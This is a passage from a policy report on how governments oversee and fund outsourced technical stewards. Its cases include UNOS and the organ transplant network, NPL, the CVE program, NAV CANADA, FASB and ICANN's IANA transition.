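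Shepard was right that UNOS could not close a failing organisation. But the network could investigate members, put them on probation and refer them to the health secretary, so it had more influence than "not a regulator" suggests. The record number of transplants is little guide to how many more a better-run network might have achieved. On security, GAO reported that the health department's inspector general had concluded in December 2024 that a moderately skilled attacker could seriously harm the matching system. HRSA has since carried out the inspector general's recommendations.

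Shepard also told the senators that UNOS had won each contract through a competitive process. This was formally true, but The Hill reported that nobody else had ever bid. One reason is that UNOS owned the software that matches organs to patients. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that UNOS considered the code a trade secret and wanted $55 million for it if the government changed contractors. If a better contractor had been worth $10 million a year, the government would have needed five and a half years to recover that cost, and the contract UNOS signed in 2019 lasted only five.

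This dependence affected even routine supervision. Federal rules required HRSA to assess UNOS's performance every year. HRSA staff told GAO they had decided not to, because only UNOS could run the matching system and they feared poor ratings might disrupt contract renewals and patient care. New contracting officials discovered in March 2025 that the assessments were missing and began to write them. UNOS disputed those as well. In the 1997 model's terms, UNOS was very hard to replace, even though HRSA had the legal right to choose someone else whenever the contract expired.

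### What the change of contractors achieved

In July 2023 Congress passed the Securing the U.S. Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Act, which became law that September. It lets the government divide the work among several contractors and have a different contractor support the network's board. HRSA then created a separate legal entity for the network and held a special election for the board, according to HRSA's *Modernizing the Nation’s Organ Donation, Procurement, and Transplantation System*.

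The table lists the main changes by August 2026.

| Work | Who does it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Matching software, organ centre and data | UNOS | Contract ends by 29 December 2026 |
| Support for the board | American Institutes for Research | Board now separate from UNOS |
| Patient safety and compliance | General Dynamics Information Technology, with Arbor Research | Awarded 29 May 2026 |
| Policy and committee support | New contractor | Awarded 27 July 2026 |
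| Collection of the registration fee | HRSA | Formerly UNOS |
| Coordination of the contractors | PCI Professional Services | Took over from Summome in 2026 |

The matching system has proved the hardest part to transfer. In December 2025 HRSA awarded UNOS another $48.7 million to keep running it, along with the centre that helps hospitals place organs at any hour, according to SAM Daily's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN)* (2025). UNOS (2026), which called the software proprietary, said the extension consists of four three-month periods that HRSA can use or decline. According to GAO, HRSA had earlier hired a contractor to find improvements to the existing system, but the government cancelled the contract in spring 2025 after a review by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

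UNOS's work on patient safety and policy ended on 29 December 2025, before HRSA had contractors ready to take over. HRSA's *June 2026 update* (2026) dates the new safety contract to 29 May, five months later. HRSA did not award the contract for supporting policy committees until 27 July (HRSA, 2026). In *Continuity of Patient Safety Activities for the OPTN*, HRSA had promised to keep all critical safety work going in the meantime.

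The two sides blame each other for the poor handover. UNOS (2025) said it had repeatedly asked for transition terms, HRSA had refused, and the new contract gave it no authority to help its successors. In an open letter published by UNOS, its departing chief executive, Maureen McBride, wrote that some safety and policy work would stop until HRSA took it over or found new contractors. UNOS had an interest in making its removal look dangerous, but the award dates support its complaint about the gap. HRSA also had reason to find UNOS a difficult partner, because UNOS said it would not disclose proprietary information to outside contractors without formal authorisation. That may have been a proper precaution, but it also protected UNOS's position.

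The new arrangements have already produced some results. HRSA reopened a case that the network had closed without action, about alleged dangers to patients at an organ recovery organisation in Kentucky, and found what GAO described as a concerning pattern of risk. In August 2026 the health department moved to decertify the organisation that serves Kentucky, and the network's board approved stronger protections for potential donors whose hearts have not yet stopped, according to HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026). The government could already investigate and decertify organisations before 2023, so these results are not all due to the new contractors, but HRSA was now much more willing to act.

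Progress on organ allocation is less clear. In 2024, 19 per cent of allocations went to patients out of the matching system's order, which can bypass people who should have had the first offer. HRSA now compiles compliance reports on all 55 organ recovery organisations, and a working group had drafted three proposals by January 2026, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). In January GAO criticised HRSA for having no detailed plan for the next phase of the reforms. There is not yet good evidence that changing contractors has helped more patients get organs.

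The reforms have also cost money. HRSA had refused the network's requests to raise its registration fee because it was unhappy with the fee's transparency. After taking over collection, it approved a 22 per cent increase, from $1,036 to $1,268 for each patient a hospital adds to the list. HRSA attributes the rise to new policies and government directives, and has promised to publish quarterly figures on how the money is spent.

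### Return: the National Physical Laboratory

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) keeps the country's primary measurement standards. Hospitals, for example, rely on its calibrations to deliver the right dose in radiotherapy. In 1995 the government brought in a subsidiary of Serco, a company that specialises in public contracts, to run the laboratory, but kept ownership of the site, the equipment and the name. At about the same time it sold two other laboratories, the National Engineering Laboratory and the Laboratory of the Government Chemist, and in 1997 it sold BRE.

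In November 2012 the science minister, David Willetts, announced that the government would not give Serco another long contract. He wanted the laboratory to work more closely with universities and to do more fundamental research alongside its services to business. He did not cite poor performance by Serco as the reason. After a short extension, the government took over the operating company on 1 January 2015 and brought in the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey as partners.

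Return was comparatively easy because the government already owned most of what the laboratory needed. The staff worked for the operating company, so they could keep their employer when its owner changed. Nobody had to copy the measurement standards, rebuild the instruments or persuade customers to trust a new name. The laboratory also remained a company, which shows that a government can take back a function without making its scientists civil servants.

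The buildings could have made this much harder. In 1998 the government signed a 25-year deal with Laser, a company owned by Serco and the construction firm John Laing, to build and manage new laboratories on the site. Some rooms could not meet strict requirements for temperature and vibration, and work fell badly behind. The government and Laser ended the deal in 2004, and the government paid £75 million for Laser's interest in the buildings, according to the National Audit Office, which examines public spending. If the contract had survived, a company part-owned by Serco would still have been managing the buildings when Serco stopped running the science.

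The conditions for NPL's return were favourable. The government planned the change two years ahead, the laboratory was working well, and there was no emergency. The case is good evidence that return is possible when the state keeps the assets, but weaker evidence that a government could rescue a failing laboratory in the same way. Britain had no comparable option with BRE because it had sold the organisation outright. The United States moved further from a right of return when it ended its contract with ICANN in 2016.

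### What makes the powers usable

To use any of these powers, an agency needs staff who understand the work. FERC set up an Office of Electric Reliability in 2007, so it has engineers who can argue with NERC about a draft. HRSA had to enlarge its transplant division before it could divide up UNOS's work. Britain's housing department, by contrast, lost ready access to expert advice when the government sold BRE. An agency without such staff may approve whatever the steward sends it or reject good proposals.

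A government's expertise is also easy to cut, because the harm takes years to appear. While a steward performs well, its supervisors look unnecessary. By the time it starts to fail, the people who could have spotted the problem may have left, some of them perhaps to work for the steward.

Ownership of software and data matters just as much. A government that pays for software can insist on owning the code or on a permanent licence to use and change it. It can do the same with data, and UNOS's case shows that this is worthwhile. UNOS used the network's data to produce extra reports for hospitals, and the fee for them brought in about $9.6 million in 2024. Some hospitals may not have known that the fee was optional. UNOS also decided whether to charge for requests for the data, including its own requests. GAO found that HRSA reviewed requests involving identifiable patients but relied on UNOS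 to report them.

Legal ownership of a system is of limited use without the documents and staff needed to run it. A government can check whether it has what it needs by asking another team to install the software from the government's files and run it on old data. For AI evaluations, such a trial would show whether a second organisation could reproduce past scores before the government had to depend on that organisation. The files would have to include any held-out questions, because the new steward could not repeat the tests with open-source software alone.

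A change of steward also goes better if the old and new contractors overlap for a while, so that the new one handles real cases while the old one can still correct its mistakes. This means paying two organisations for the same work, and the departing one has little reason to help. The government should therefore write the duty to help, and the payment for it, into the original contract. By the time UNOS asked for transition terms in 2025, it was negotiating over its own removal, and neither side had much reason to trust the other.

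Governments can also avoid depending on one contractor by splitting the work among several. HRSA can now replace the firm that runs its website without disturbing the organ centre. But someone has to make the parts fit together. HRSA hired a separate contractor to do that, and had already replaced that contractor by August 2026. Splitting the work also achieves little if one contractor still owns the part that all the others need.

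Closer government control also brings risks. During the federal shutdown in autumn 2025, the government told UNOS to pause much of the network's work, which UNOS said had not happened in earlier shutdowns. UNOS also sent 90 employees home without pay, citing the shutdown and $10 million it said the government owed it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Organ transplant network faces disruption amid shutdown*. Using a private contractor may not protect a function from politics if a government agency decides each day what work may continue.

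### Who controls the supervisors

Congress has often assigned the supervision of sensitive industries to commissions whose members the President could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect of duty. This protection was meant to let commissioners make unpopular decisions. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (No. 25-332), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the protection was unconstitutional for members of the FTC. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the same protection in 1935.

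The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in federal court, all of which the Court regarded as executive work. The dissenting justices answered that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. In a separate ruling that day, the Federal Reserve's governors kept their protection from removal. The dissent asked why the Federal Reserve should be the exception, and the majority answered that it has a distinct history.

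The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but similar protections at other commissions, including FERC, now appear legally weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The President can therefore probably dismiss at will the commissioners who supervise the racing authority and NERC. Less has changed for the transplant network, because HRSA is part of a department whose secretary the President could always dismiss.

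Legitimacy is a serious argument for presidential control of commissioners. Voters can hold a President responsible for a bad grid standard more easily than they can a commissioner few of them have heard of. But presidential control also risks making stewardship less durable and less independent of industry. A new administration can change a commission's membership at once, and a company that dislikes a steward's rules can complain to the White House. If the President agrees, commissioners who refuse to act may lose their jobs.

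The ruling also changes the value of the powers governments keep. The FTC's power to rewrite racing rules helped to save the racing law in court, but it now also lets a President who controls the FTC rewrite them. FERC, by contrast, can block a grid standard or order a new one, but NERC writes the text. A steward with its own experts and control over drafting may therefore be better protected from sudden political changes, but that protection also makes it harder to correct if the industry captures it.

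Congress can still limit a commission by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority for certain decisions, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Such rules can also leave a supervisor unable to act. FERC needs three commissioners for a quorum, and for about six months in 2017 it had too few to make major decisions.

The ruling may eventually affect private stewards themselves. If the courts accept Berry's argument that the directors of some private bodies must be appointed in the same way as federal officers, they would also have to decide whether the President can dismiss those directors. The President could then be able to remove the board of a steward that was created to keep technical work at a distance from politics.

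## How stewards are funded, and what happens when the money stops

A government that provides all of a steward's funding can stop the steward's work by withholding money, without vetoing a rule or dismissing a director. A steward that earns its own income avoids this risk but faces others. The CVE catalogue is funded by a government contract, Canada's air traffic control company by fees from its users, and the American board that writes accounting standards largely by a levy. Each has had at least one crisis that tested its funding or its independence.

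### How a software flaw gets its number

Most flaws get their numbers from organisations other than MITRE. More than 530 organisations, known as CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign them, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). They include software companies, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies, and each covers a defined area, such as its own products.

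A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it to the software's maker. If the maker is a numbering authority, it reserves a number for the flaw, such as CVE-2021-44228 for one in the logging tool Log4j. The maker normally keeps the details private while it works on a fix, then publishes a record that describes the flaw, lists the affected products and links to further information. If no authority covers the product, the researcher can ask MITRE for a number. Bodies called Roots recruit the numbering authorities and check their records, and CISA and MITRE oversee the Roots.

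Each CVE number should refer to a single flaw. Otherwise a hospital could fix one flaw, mark the number as resolved and leave another open. Some records cover several flaws. The CVE Program's board minutes for September 2026 include plans to make the single-flaw rule binding. The board also wants a series of penalties for authorities that break the rules, ending in removal from the program.

Scanners use CVE numbers to check computers for known flaws, and software companies use them to label their fixes. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, wrote that the agency's list of flaws that attackers are exploiting would not be possible without CVE (*The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*). Several countries have written CVE into their laws, according to board members quoted in The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*.

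US federal money paid for 2,264 of the nearly 23,500 records the CVE program published in the six months to mid-September 2025, or just under 10 per cent. Other organisations wrote the rest at their own expense. The Record put the value of MITRE's contract at $57.8 million, which also covers related projects such as a list of common types of software weakness. For CVE, the contract mainly supports the website and about a dozen analysts. Without this small operation, the program's several hundred contributors would have no common place to publish and nobody to settle disputes over CVE numbers.

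### The contract that nearly lapsed

Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice-president, warned the board on 15 April 2025 that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and "all manner of critical infrastructure". CISA granted an 11-month extension that night. According to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*, the extension was an option already in the contract, so CISA only had to decide in time and did not have to negotiate new terms. An agency official later blamed the delay on a broad internal review of contracts.

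The next day, a MITRE spokesperson told IT Brew (2025) that "the CVE site will not be going down today." By then other organisations had started preparing for a future without MITRE. The CVE Foundation launched the same day, and one of its officers, Kent Landfield, said its founders had spent the past year planning to move CVE to a dedicated non-profit. The scare therefore made an existing disagreement public. Luxembourg's new numbering scheme was designed to work with existing CVE numbers, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered.

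These precautions made sense for each organisation but could have harmed the catalogue. If two bodies had numbered the same flaws separately, security teams would have needed a third list to match the two sets of numbers. A shared catalogue can lose much of its value before service stops if its users expect an interruption and start moving elsewhere.

### Who leads the program?

CISA responded in September 2025 by claiming the program for itself. Andersen wrote that the mandate to lead it "belongs to this agency" and that private bodies would put shareholder value ahead of national security. The point about shareholder value is weak against MITRE or the CVE Foundation, since neither has shareholders. CISA made a better argument in its planning document, that software companies may want to play down flaws to protect their sales and reputation. But software companies already write many of the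 records under CISA's sponsorship, so public funding has not removed that conflict of interest.

Several board members disputed CISA's claim to lead, telling The Record anonymously that the US government was one of about 470 contributors and did not set the program's strategy. Many contributors did write the records, but CISA was still paying for the centre that coordinated the program. CISA has three of the board's 24 seats and cannot appoint the other members. Even so, Tod Beardsley, a board member who used to work at CISA, wrote in an article for the security company runZero (2026) that paying for everything gives the agency outsized influence.

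The board learned on 21 January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", when the 11-month extension was due to end. According to Brumfield's report for CSO Online (2026), CVE used to compete with other projects for whatever was left in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, understood that CISA would now fund it before those projects. This should protect CVE from losing money to other CISA projects, but it offers less protection if Congress or the White House cuts CISA itself, which has already lost money and staff.

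The new contract is secret, even from the board. One member asked for it at several meetings, but MITRE refused, citing legal protections for its agreement with CISA. A freedom of information request also went unanswered. A person close to the program told CSO Online that the agreement was "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The board mostly advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions. Board members are the people best placed to judge MITRE's work, but they do not know what the government has paid it to do.

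Secrecy matters more as the number of records grows, because fixed funding then pays for less checking of each one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new contract allows for this growth, and they cannot easily see its effect on quality without the baseline figures that CISA has withheld. Tom Alrich, who works on a system for identifying software, told Starks that a large and growing share of new records lacks an identifier that a computer can use to find the affected product.

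### Europe and Congress

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has built its own vulnerability database that uses CVE numbers. ENISA became a numbering authority in 2024 and a Root in November 2025, and now wants to join CISA and MITRE at the top level. About a fifth of the numbering authorities are European. If ENISA succeeds, a second government body will be able to supervise authorities and support the catalogue, which would make a lapse in US funding less dangerous.

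Europe could still split from the CVE system. CSO Online reported early discussions about changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. Some Europeans do not want to send technical data about flaws to a program funded by the US government, and paying MITRE more reliably would not resolve that objection.

In June 2026, two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would write CISA's role into law. The amendment would put the program under CISA's authority and give it a 15-member board that sets policy. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members, after considering recommendations from Congress, industry and others, and could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

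runZero pointed to a useful change in the funding rules. CISA could keep money for CVE until it was spent, so that it would not expire at the end of a financial year, and could also accept voluntary contributions from abroad. But Congress would still have to provide the American money in the first place. The amendment would make CVE harder to forget without guaranteeing that anyone paid for it.

According to Beardsley, the House Rules Committee cleared the amendment for debate on 29 June, but the House voted down the whole package of debating rules the next day. Government Executive reported in August that the committee had not selected the amendment, which therefore missed a vote in July. Both accounts could be right if the committee dropped the amendment from a second package, though neither includes that detail. Either way, the House had not voted on it by early August. The Senate's version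 of the defence bill did not mention CVE when Beardsley wrote, so supporters would have needed to add the text in later negotiations.

CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office helped oversee CVE, welcomed legal recognition but warned Congress against prescribing too much detail. Cerkovnik cited a pilot that will let selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their own models find. A law that fixed who could join the program or sit on its board might slow such changes. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Cerkovnik was leaving. A permanent legal role for CISA would not by itself keep the staff who know how the program works.

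CVE's history suggests that funding through a government contract is reliable in a recession, because the government can keep paying when industry cannot, but vulnerable to a change of priorities or a late signature. The payer also gains influence that is not set out in the formal rules. There is no good evidence that CISA has used its money to change how CVE records describe flaws, but it has used its position as sponsor to resist a transfer to another steward.

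### User fees: NAV CANADA

Canada's transport department ran air traffic control until 1996. A federal pay freeze had made it hard to recruit and keep controllers, and a new computer system was late and over budget. On 1 November that year, the government sold the service for C$1.5 billion to NAV CANADA, a new non-profit company that borrowed the money to buy it. The transport department continued to regulate safety but no longer ran the service it regulated.

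NAV CANADA has no shareholders. Its board has 15 seats, and the groups with most at stake fill ten of them:

| Who chooses | Seats |
|---|---|
| Airlines | 4 |
| Federal government | 3 |
| Unions | 2 |
| Business and private aviation | 1 |
| The ten directors above, choosing independent members | 4 |
| The board, choosing the chief executive | 1 |

Serving politicians, civil servants and airline employees cannot be directors, so the airlines can choose somebody who understands their business, but not one of their own executives. The airlines also need support from other groups to win a vote.

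Airlines pay for air traffic control on the way to their destination according to the formula

fee = R × √W × D

where R is the rate, W is the aircraft's maximum take-off weight and D is the distance it flies in Canadian-controlled airspace. An aircraft four times as heavy pays twice as much for the same route. A heavy aircraft does not take twice as much of a controller's time, but it usually carries more paying passengers. There are separate charges for services near airports, and most small private aircraft pay a flat fee.

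NAV CANADA sets its own rates, unlike the American transplant network, which needed HRSA's approval to raise its registration fee. By law, the company may not set rates that are expected to bring in more than it needs, now or in future, or that encourage pilots to do something less safe to avoid a charge. Users who think it has broken these rules can appeal to a federal agency. Strong traffic allowed the company to cut its rates in 2016 and 2017.

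This system is vulnerable to a fall in traffic, and the pandemic tested it. By April 2020 traffic had fallen by well over half, but the company still had to watch all of Canadian airspace. If a steward's costs are fixed and the use of its service falls by a share d, it must raise its fees by d/(1 − d) to break even, so fees have to double when traffic halves. The increase would come when airlines could least afford it, and might keep even more aircraft on the ground.

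NAV CANADA raised its rates by an average of 29.5 per cent on 1 September 2020. If costs had stayed the same, the increase would have offset a fall in traffic of only about 23 per cent, and the company let airlines delay paying the first year's increase. It covered more of the gap by borrowing, including about C$850 million from bond investors in May. It also cut costs, and by late September it had cut about 720 jobs, or 14 per cent of its workforce. The company also received the federal wage subsidy, which was open to employers in many industries that had lost income.

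NAV CANADA kept the service running without returning to government, but it needed loans as well as fees. Lenders provided them because they expected flights to recover and knew that airlines would then have to use the company's services. A small non-profit with a single uncertain product could not have borrowed on such terms.

Some of the damage appeared later, because the company let trainee controllers go in 2020 and controllers take years to train. When traffic returned, airlines complained that staff shortages were causing delays, and the company was still trying to fill the gaps in 2025. The pandemic cuts were only part of the cause, since many trainees fail the course and experienced controllers retire. But a steward can get through a crisis financially by cutting training it will need afterward.

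Although NAV CANADA could set its own rates, local opposition also limited how much it could save by cutting services. The company studied whether to close control towers at seven airports, including Regina and Whitehorse. Pilots, unions and local politicians objected, and in April 2021 it said it would keep all seven open.

### The same shocks in the United States

The United States left air traffic control with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Congress funds from aviation taxes and general revenue. The pandemic caused fewer problems for the FAA than for NAV CANADA. Congress suspended the main taxes on air tickets in March 2020 but later moved $14 billion of general revenue into the fund that pays for much of the FAA's work, so the agency did not have to double its charges or borrow against future flights.

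The FAA had far more trouble when politicians could not agree on a budget. During the shutdown of 2018–19, American controllers worked for 35 days without pay. On the last day, too few came to work at two control centres on the east coast, and flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a time. In the longer shutdown of autumn 2025, the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports as more controllers stayed away. Canadian controllers kept getting paid during both shutdowns because their wages did not depend on a vote in Canada's parliament.

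Neither system handled every shock well. A government can borrow more cheaply than any steward when an industry collapses, but a steward funded by its own fees can keep operating through a government budget dispute. A government promise to lend to NAV CANADA if traffic fell below an agreed level might have protected it best. The promise would have cost little in normal years, though it might have led airlines and the company to save less for a crisis.

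Users who pay a steward's fees usually want them to be lower. This pressure can make the steward more efficient, but it can also discourage it from keeping spare staff and equipment for emergencies. NAV CANADA has a monopoly, so airlines cannot punish it for being strict by switching to a more lenient air traffic control provider. Their fees therefore threaten its independence less than a manufacturer's payments threaten the independence of a testing house, because the manufacturer can take its product to another one.

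### A levy: the accounting standards board

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) has written the accounting rules for American companies since 1973. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has the power to write the rules itself but leaves most of the work to the board. Although accounting rules protect investors' savings more than physical safety, the case is useful because the board's main source of income changed while its job stayed the same.

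Before 2002 the board's parent foundation raised money from accounting firms, companies and other donors, and sold copies of the standards. Many donors had to follow those standards or audit companies that did. They could show displeasure by giving less, even if they never openly threatened to.

By early 2001, the international counterpart of FASB had asked Enron, an American energy company, for $500,000 over five years. In an email at the time, Enron's auditor reported that the company wanted to know whether the money would bring it any formal or informal access to the standard-setting process. Enron collapsed that December after hiding large debts through misleading accounts, and the email came out at a Senate hearing two months later. It shows that at least one company thought a donation might buy influence, though not that Enron got any.

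Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It requires companies with shares on the American market to pay for an accounting standards body that the SEC recognises, and describes the aim as an "independent, stable source of funding". The SEC confirmed FASB in that role in April 2003, and the board's foundation stopped taking donations for its work. The smallest companies are exempt. Each of the others pays

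levy = B × m/M

where B is the amount the board needs from the levy that year, m is the company's average market value and M is the total for all the companies that pay. If the board needs $30 million, a company with a thousandth of the total value owes $30,000, and one with 5 per cent owes $1.5 million.

A stock market crash does not reduce FASB's income, because FASB sets a budget and divides it among companies in proportion to their market value. If every company loses 40 per cent of its value, each one's share of the total is unchanged, and so is its bill. If some companies go bankrupt, the rest pay slightly more. NAV CANADA's income, by contrast, falls when air traffic does.

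### Did the levy make the board more independent?

The fight over share options offers a rough test of whether the levy helped FASB resist pressure. Companies often gave executives the right to buy shares at a fixed price, but did not have to count this pay as a cost. In 1993 FASB proposed that they should. Companies protested, and in May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan. The board gave in and let companies put the cost in a footnote. Ten years later, now funded by the levy, it tried again. The House voted 312 to 111 for a bill to block most of the change, but the Senate did not take it up, and FASB issued the rule in December 2004.

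The levy may have helped, because companies could no longer cut off the board's money. But Enron and other scandals had made politicians much less willing to defend flattering accounts, and some large companies had already begun to count options voluntarily. The political change probably mattered more, since Congress did more than donors to force the board's first retreat.

The 2008 financial crisis showed that a levy does not stop an industry from lobbying. Banks had to report some investments at market prices, which had fallen sharply, and they wanted more freedom to use their own estimates. On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to act quickly or Congress would. The board eased its guidance three weeks later. It had serious technical reasons to allow some flexibility, because forced sales can push prices very low, but the threat did a lot to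 speed up the change.

Politicians can also interfere with the levy. A company can no longer punish the board by refusing to pay, but it can ask Congress to hold up the levy. The SEC reviews the levy every year, and in 2013 the White House budget office decided that automatic federal spending cuts applied to the board's income, even though none of it came from general taxes. In 2025 House Republicans put a clause in a spending bill that would have held up the levy unless FASB withdrew a rule requiring companies to disclose more about their income taxes.

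A levy also takes some useful pressure off the board, because companies have to pay even if its standards are confusing or its work is slow. Canadian airlines at least fill seats on NAV CANADA's board. A board funded by a levy needs some other source of pressure, such as public accounts, open meetings and a regular review by people who use its work.

### What the three sources can pay for

Suppose that three stewards each cost 100 a year to run. One has a contract, another charges for each use of its service, and the third can divide its approved budget among an industry. Before any of them changes its prices or budget, their income over the next year would look like this:

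| Shock | Contract | User fees | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government ends its payments | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Use of the service halves | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Use of the service doubles | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| A hostile legislature repeals the power to charge | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The levy looks safest, but governments cannot create one for every function. A levy needs a law, a clear list of who must pay and a way to collect. These were easy to arrange for companies on the American stock market but would be harder to arrange for software, because volunteers maintain some of the most important programs and many large suppliers are abroad.

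User fees would also work less well for CVE than the table suggests. Its workload is rising quickly, and a charge for each number would bring in more money as it rises. But a software company could avoid the charge by leaving a flaw out of the catalogue or putting several under one number. For much the same reason, Canada's law forbids air traffic charges that reward unsafe behaviour. Charging readers would be no better, because small security teams might stop using the catalogue, and CISA has promised to keep the data free.

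Voluntary contributions from companies and foreign governments could add to CISA's money without these problems. CISA has said it will look for more varied funding, and its rivals at the CVE Foundation also want CVE to depend less on one government. But such contributions would bring back the difficulty FASB had before 2002, especially if the donors were companies whose products appear in the catalogue. Many small gifts with no board seats attached would be safer than a few large ones, though they would take more work to collect.

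A reserve helps a steward funded by any of these sources. A steward with three months of costs saved can run for three months with no income, or six months with half its usual income. A reserve of that size would have given CVE's board time to arrange a transfer in April 2025, when it had one day. A long notice period in the contract can also give a steward time, but only if the money for that period is already available. American agencies generally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet provided, so the most practical part of the CVE amendment may be the clause that lets unspent money carry over.

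## Who a steward answers to once the government has left

In 2016 the US government let its contract with ICANN, which coordinates internet names and numbers, expire. ICANN lost no income, because the government paid nothing under the contract, but the government could no longer give the work to another organization. The government had insisted that ICANN first create other ways for people to hold it to account.

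### The IANA functions

ICANN maintains three sets of public lists, a job known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions.

- Names: the organisation that runs each top-level domain, such as .com, .org or .fr, and the computers that hold its records.
- Numbers: the blocks of internet addresses that ICANN gives to five regional registries, which pass them on to network operators.
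- Protocol parameters: codes that programs share, such as 404 for a web page that does not exist.

The lists work only if everybody uses the same ones. If there were two rival lists of names, the same web address could lead to a bank in one country and a fraudster in another.

The computer scientist Jon Postel kept the lists for many years at the University of Southern California, with US government funding. By 1998 the government thought the arrangement was out of date. Drazek, Carter and colleagues, who helped design the later transition, list the reasons it gave: the internet had become commercial, more of its users lived abroad, and businesses wanted a more formal manager. ICANN was founded that year and took on the work under agreements with the Department of Commerce.

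### What the government gave up

Commerce's power came from being the customer under a contract with an end date, according to an essay by the trade publication BTW Media. It did not write the rules for names or numbers, but it could inspect the work, change the requirements, invite rival bids and make ICANN help a successor. In 2012 it cancelled a round of bidding because no proposal met its requirements, then ran another and awarded the work. Its officials also approved each change to the names list before Verisign, the company that runs .com, made it.

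The government seldom used these powers, but ICANN always knew who would decide on its next term. The drawback was that one country held this power over a service the whole world used. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made this arrangement harder to defend, although they had nothing to do with ICANN.

In March 2014 Commerce announced it would give up its oversight role if ICANN's community could agree on a replacement. The plan needed broad support, and it had to keep the system secure and open and meet the needs of the people who relied on IANA. Commerce also ruled out any plan to replace it with a government or intergovernmental body.

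The announcement surprised most of the people involved in ICANN. Many of them supported the change but worried that nobody would be able to control ICANN's board. At a meeting in London that June, the groups that make policy for domains such as .com issued their first joint statement, which called for stronger accountability. A working group then tested its proposals against 38 imagined crises, including insolvency and capture by governments or powerful companies. The work took a year longer than planned. Four American states sued at the last moment to stop the transition, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the government's oversight of ICANN ended on 1 October 2016.

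### What replaced the contract

ICANN moved the IANA staff into a separate non-profit company, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). PTI has its own accounts, contracts and records, so a successor could see what it would have to take over. But ICANN is PTI's only member, funds it, and elects all five of its directors, three of whom work for ICANN or PTI.

The users of the three lists got different terms. The five regional registries signed a service agreement with ICANN for numbers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, kept a long-standing agreement covering protocol parameters. Each group therefore has its own contract and can reconsider who maintains its list.

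The registries that run top-level domains had no single legal body that could sign a contract for them, so ICANN became the customer of its own affiliate, PTI. The contract for names gives rights only to ICANN and PTI, so a registry that receives bad service cannot sue under it. ICANN's bylaws require it to enforce the contract. But if PTI failed because ICANN had underfunded it, ICANN would have to enforce the contract over a failure it had helped to cause.

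Two bodies check PTI's work on names. A committee made up mainly of registry representatives examines its performance every month. A wider review, held at least every five years, also considers whether the contract still suits the people who depend on it.

A third body, the Empowered Community, oversees ICANN itself. Its members are five groups within ICANN, representing the regional address registries, country-code domains, generic domains such as .com, ordinary users and governments. Together they can reject budgets and plans, block changes to the bylaws, and remove individual directors or the whole board. They can enforce these powers under California law. Removing the whole board takes the support of four of the five groups. If the groups reject a budget, a caretaker budget keeps the service going.

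### If the operator failed today

BTW Media's account of ICANN's bylaws gives this route for replacing PTI as keeper of the names list:

1. Registries complain, and PTI has to analyse the failure and produce a plan to fix it.
2. If the problem persists, the monthly committee can refer it to two councils, one for country-code domains and one for generic domains. It cannot start a change of operator itself.
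3. After a consultation, both councils must vote by large majorities for a special review.
4. If the review team recommends considering a new operator, both councils and ICANN's board must agree to set up a working group.
5. The working group consults the public, can invite bids, and recommends an operator.
6. Both councils and the board must approve the recommendation. The Empowered Community can make the board reconsider a refusal.
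7. ICANN signs a contract with the new operator and pays specified costs of the change, while PTI helps with the transfer.

Replacing PTI therefore takes eight approvals by three bodies, although a regular five-year review can skip the first two approvals. These requirements protect PTI from a rival's campaign or a passing quarrel. They would also slow its removal if it were gradually getting worse, because each body could reasonably ask for one more attempt to fix the problems. The bodies would probably agree sooner after a sudden, severe failure, but nobody has tried the procedure.

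BTW Media argues that the transition left no independent party able to decide alone that IANA needs a new operator. This criticism is fair for names, but much less so for numbers and protocol parameters, whose users have their own agreements. Having a single customer does not guarantee action either, as the American transplant network showed, but it does make clear who is to blame when bad work is tolerated.

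### Who owns the name

A new operator could copy the public lists, but people and software look for them under the IANA name and at iana.org. If the old operator owned the name and the domain, it could refuse to give them up or demand a high price. The planners of the transition therefore decided that the operator should not own them.

Crépin-Leblond's *IANA Intellectual Property* (2026) describes how the law firm Sidley Austin compared three possible owners for the IANA trademarks and domain names: ICANN, PTI and an independent trust. A trust would be the most complicated to run, but it would separate the name from the operator and protect the name if ICANN became insolvent. The regional registries' planning team had already proposed moving the trademarks and domain names out of ICANN, according to AFRINIC's *Agreements on IANA Intellectual Property Rights (IPR)*.

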